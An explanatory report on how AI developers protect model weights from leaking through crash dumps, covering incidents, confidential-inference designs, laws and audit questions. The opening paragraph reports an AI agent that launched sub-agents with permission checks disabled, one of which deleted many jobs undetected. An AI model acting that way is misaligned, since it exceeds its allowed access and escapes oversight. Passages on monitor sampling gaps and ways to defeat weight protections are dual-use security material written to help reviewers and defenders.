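In one case, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, staff might not have noticed.

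In another failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a new filter over them, and it found no worrying misuse. Investigators cannot go back and check a crash dump that has been deleted.

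In the third case, Claude models had unintended internet access during security tests. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic told Congress that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. According to the letter, there was no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

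Anthropic's first search missed some of the transcripts. The company came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and found another incident in them, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Like Okta, which had logs of its stolen files, Anthropic already had the evidence but had not looked in the right place. The outside review helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to collect its records.

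### Other developers

In policies published in 2025, Anthropic's main competitors described their security for model weights mostly in general terms. xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Microsoft, which now develops frontier models as well as hosting them, promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Google DeepMind linked dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. Meta said it would let only a small team access a high-risk model, and OpenAI included independent audits among its security controls.

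A customer cannot learn from statements this general where a crash dump goes or who can open it. As with Anthropic, a company may have strict internal rules that it has not published. Microsoft, however, has said that it restricts access to production crash dumps. It said this about its cloud services after the 2023 breach, and did not say whether the restriction covers the systems that run its AI models.

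A reviewer also has to ask whether the cloud provider can access the memory of the machines the developer uses. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for the AI company's encrypted service, warns that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. The provider's administrators could then make dumps even if the developer had banned them on its own systems.

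### Designs that restrict debugging copies

In 2024, Apple published the design of Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. The servers have no remote login or interactive debugging tools, even for Apple's staff during an outage. Only the types of log entries and measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave a server, so an engineer cannot export the server's memory after a crash.

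Apple publishes the software for its production servers, so researchers can examine it for a hidden debugging tool. Apple also records each version in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change. A customer's device will send a request only to a server that can prove it is running a version in the log. But Apple built the system to protect customers' requests, and these checks cannot show whether someone has copied a model's weights from another system.

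*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, directly addresses the protection of model weights. In the paper's design, the protected program that decrypts the weights can communicate only through one predefined channel, and the hardware disables debugging inside the protected area. The paper identifies memory dumps from accelerators as a way around this protection, so the accelerators must disable those too.

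Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging each use of the decryption key. For especially risky models, a company could keep the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. If loading took ten minutes a week, an intruder could reach the service only about 0.1% of the time. Neither measure would record a copy made from memory after loading, so this design relies heavily on its ban on dumps.

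The paper lists several ways to undo the protection. An intruder with a cloud administrator's account might edit the key service's rules to grant themselves access. If a protected program can decrypt weights while in debug mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected area. An old version with a known flaw is dangerous if the key service still trusts it. Insecure backups could defeat the whole system, but they are outside the paper's scope.

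To make the design verifiable, the model's owner and the cloud provider would share the program's source code, or publish it. Each could compile the code and compare the result with the version in use. The server's hardware would then prove that the server was running that version. This is good evidence about one server's software, but it cannot rule out a readable copy of the weights elsewhere, such as one from training.

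The paper describes a reference design, and Anthropic does not state in it that its own services work this way. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules bear on how developers protect weights and report their theft:

- **The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI** is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and to decrypt the weights only into memory that does not persist. They report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused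 to sign.
- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

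The EU code comes closest to a rule about crash dumps. A readable dump on a disk would put decrypted weights in persistent storage, probably in a location missing from the register. Under SB 53, a developer could describe its main weight store accurately without mentioning dumps. The developer would not have to report a later theft of the weights as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt.

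An AI developer whose weights were stolen could repeat Microsoft's mistake by leaving a wrong explanation online for six months, despite realising soon after publication that it was wrong. The three sets of rules would not have covered Microsoft's post, which was about a signing key for email and predates all of them.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This could well cover a post that explains how weights leaked and assures readers that the developer has fixed the fault. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might protect the original post. It also does not expressly require developers to correct old statements. The developer could argue that leaving a page online does not repeat the statement, though that argument would be much weaker if staff kept sending customers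 to the page.

Under the EU code, a developer updates regulators at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved. Microsoft left its post uncorrected for 188 days, long enough for six updates. An AI developer in Microsoft's position would have had to correct its account privately or keep repeating it to officials, and the AI Act allows fines for giving officials misleading information in response to a request. The code does not require the developer to correct its public post. New York can also fine developers for false statements, but no court has yet decided whether an uncorrected page counts as one.

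A six-month delay would therefore not clearly breach any of these rules. The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation to correct significant errors promptly would apply directly to such a delay, but it is not binding.

### Six questions from the 2023 case

A reviewer could be an auditor, a regulator or a large customer. Each question in the table comes from something Microsoft could not show or got wrong. The questions are worth asking even if the 2016 key never entered a crash dump, because Microsoft could not rule out that it had.

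| Question | Failure in the 2023 case | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems can write memory to a file? | Microsoft relied on software to remove secrets from dumps and cannot show whether it worked on the 2016 key | A list covering servers, accelerators, restart snapshots and the cloud provider's tools |
| Where do those files go, and who can read them? | Staff could move dumps from production to an internet-connected network | The destinations, and the accounts with access to each |
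| Does the company log their creation, movement and deletion? | Microsoft has no log of the key leaving | An example of each kind of entry |
| Does it keep those logs as long as the model matters? | Microsoft said log retention policies explained its lack of evidence | The retention period, and the date from which it runs |
| Can it produce one real dump's full history? | Microsoft has published neither the April 2021 dump nor any record of it | The history of a dump that the reviewer chooses |
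| Which statements about an incident rest on records, and which on inference? | Microsoft published inferences as findings | The record behind each claim |

The Board wanted companies to keep logs about a key for at least two years after it expires. Weights have no expiry date, so it is harder to decide how long to keep logs about them. A sensible minimum would be the whole time a model is in service, plus any time after that when a stolen copy would still be dangerous or commercially valuable. The developer would have to estimate that additional time and explain its estimate.

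The reviewer should pick crash dumps at random and check their histories, because a company could prepare one perfect example. If one dump in ten had an incomplete history, checking a single dump would have a 10% chance of finding a gap, and checking 22 would raise that chance to about 90%. The reviewer should also search some servers for dump files and check that each appears in the company's list, since a sample drawn from the list can't include a file missing from it.

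A company may also log events without examining them. One of Anthropic's monitors checked 0.2% of the traffic from some internal uses of its models. A sample that small can reveal a common problem but is unlikely to catch a single theft. A full log of dumps would be much smaller than that traffic, and software could check every entry.

The last question applies to reassuring statements as well as explanations. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including one it had not released to the public. Anthropic reported that nobody had accessed the weights. This is plausible, because the key only let its holder send requests to the models. A reviewer should still ask whether the claim rests on logs or on what such a key is designed to allow, though either can be good evidence.

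### One crash, step by step

Suppose a program serving a model to customers crashes while 200 GB of decrypted weights are still in the server's ordinary memory. An engineer asks for the crash dump the next morning.

| Time | Event | Weight store's log | Record that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The program reads the encrypted weights and gets the decryption key | One routine entry | None needed |
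| Thursday, 23:10 | The program crashes, and the server saves a 260 GB dump | Nothing | Crash handler's entry with the program, server, file size and fingerprint |
| Friday, 09:40 | The engineer asks for the dump, and a colleague approves | Nothing | Request with both names and the reason |
| Friday, 10:05 | The dump moves to a debugging server | Nothing | Transfer entries from both servers |
| Friday, 11:00 | The engineer opens the dump and copies 10 GB to a laptop | Nothing | The debugging server's file log and a network log |
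| Friday, 17:00 | The engineer deletes the dump | Nothing | Deletion entry, and a check for backups |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the whole file. If the fingerprint is the same on both servers, the file did not change during the transfer. The 10 GB extract would have a different fingerprint, so investigators would need the file log to connect the extract to the original.

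If someone later suspected a theft, the weight store's log would show only that a program had loaded the model on Monday. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no unauthorised access to the store. Many readers would conclude that nobody had copied the weights, although the log could not rule out copying.

The other records would show who had handled the file, but not what it contained. The company should therefore search the dump for known pieces of the weights and record the result before moving the file. Once the engineer deletes the dump, that result may be the only evidence of what was in it.

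Anthropic's published controls might stop this at several points, depending on how the company has set them up. Requiring a second person's approval protects the weights only if the system treats a dump as a copy of them. A bandwidth limit at the network's outer edge might not apply to a transfer between two internal servers. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the accelerators and the protected area would not allow debugging, so the engineer would probably have to reproduce the fault elsewhere.

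### Objections from developers

Developers could reasonably object to the cost, since large AI services have many thousands of programs and some crash every day. But the company needs to keep only the log entries about each dump, not the dump itself. At 10,000 dumps a day and 1 KB of entries per dump, ten years of entries would take up 36.5 GB, less than 4% of the size of a 1 TB model. The larger cost is staff time, because someone has to connect logs from several systems and investigate the alerts.

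Slower debugging is a more serious objection. Engineers will not want to wait for approval during an outage, and some faults appear only in the live service. A company can reduce the delay by automatically giving engineers a small dump without the weights and requiring approval only for a full one, which they can study inside the protected environment. Some faults would still take longer to fix. That delay is probably worth accepting for a model whose theft would do serious harm, but it may not be for a small model whose weights the company plans to publish.

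The logs are also sensitive, since an attacker could learn from them where dumps go and which engineers handle them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for the redactions in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals. It shares the full version with all full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Developers can instead show the records to an outside reviewer in confidence. METR (2026) received non-public evidence from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Such a review does not happen every time. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report.

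Even without a review, a developer could publish how many full memory dumps it made in a year, how many of those had a complete history, and how long it keeps the logs. These figures would be of little use to a thief.
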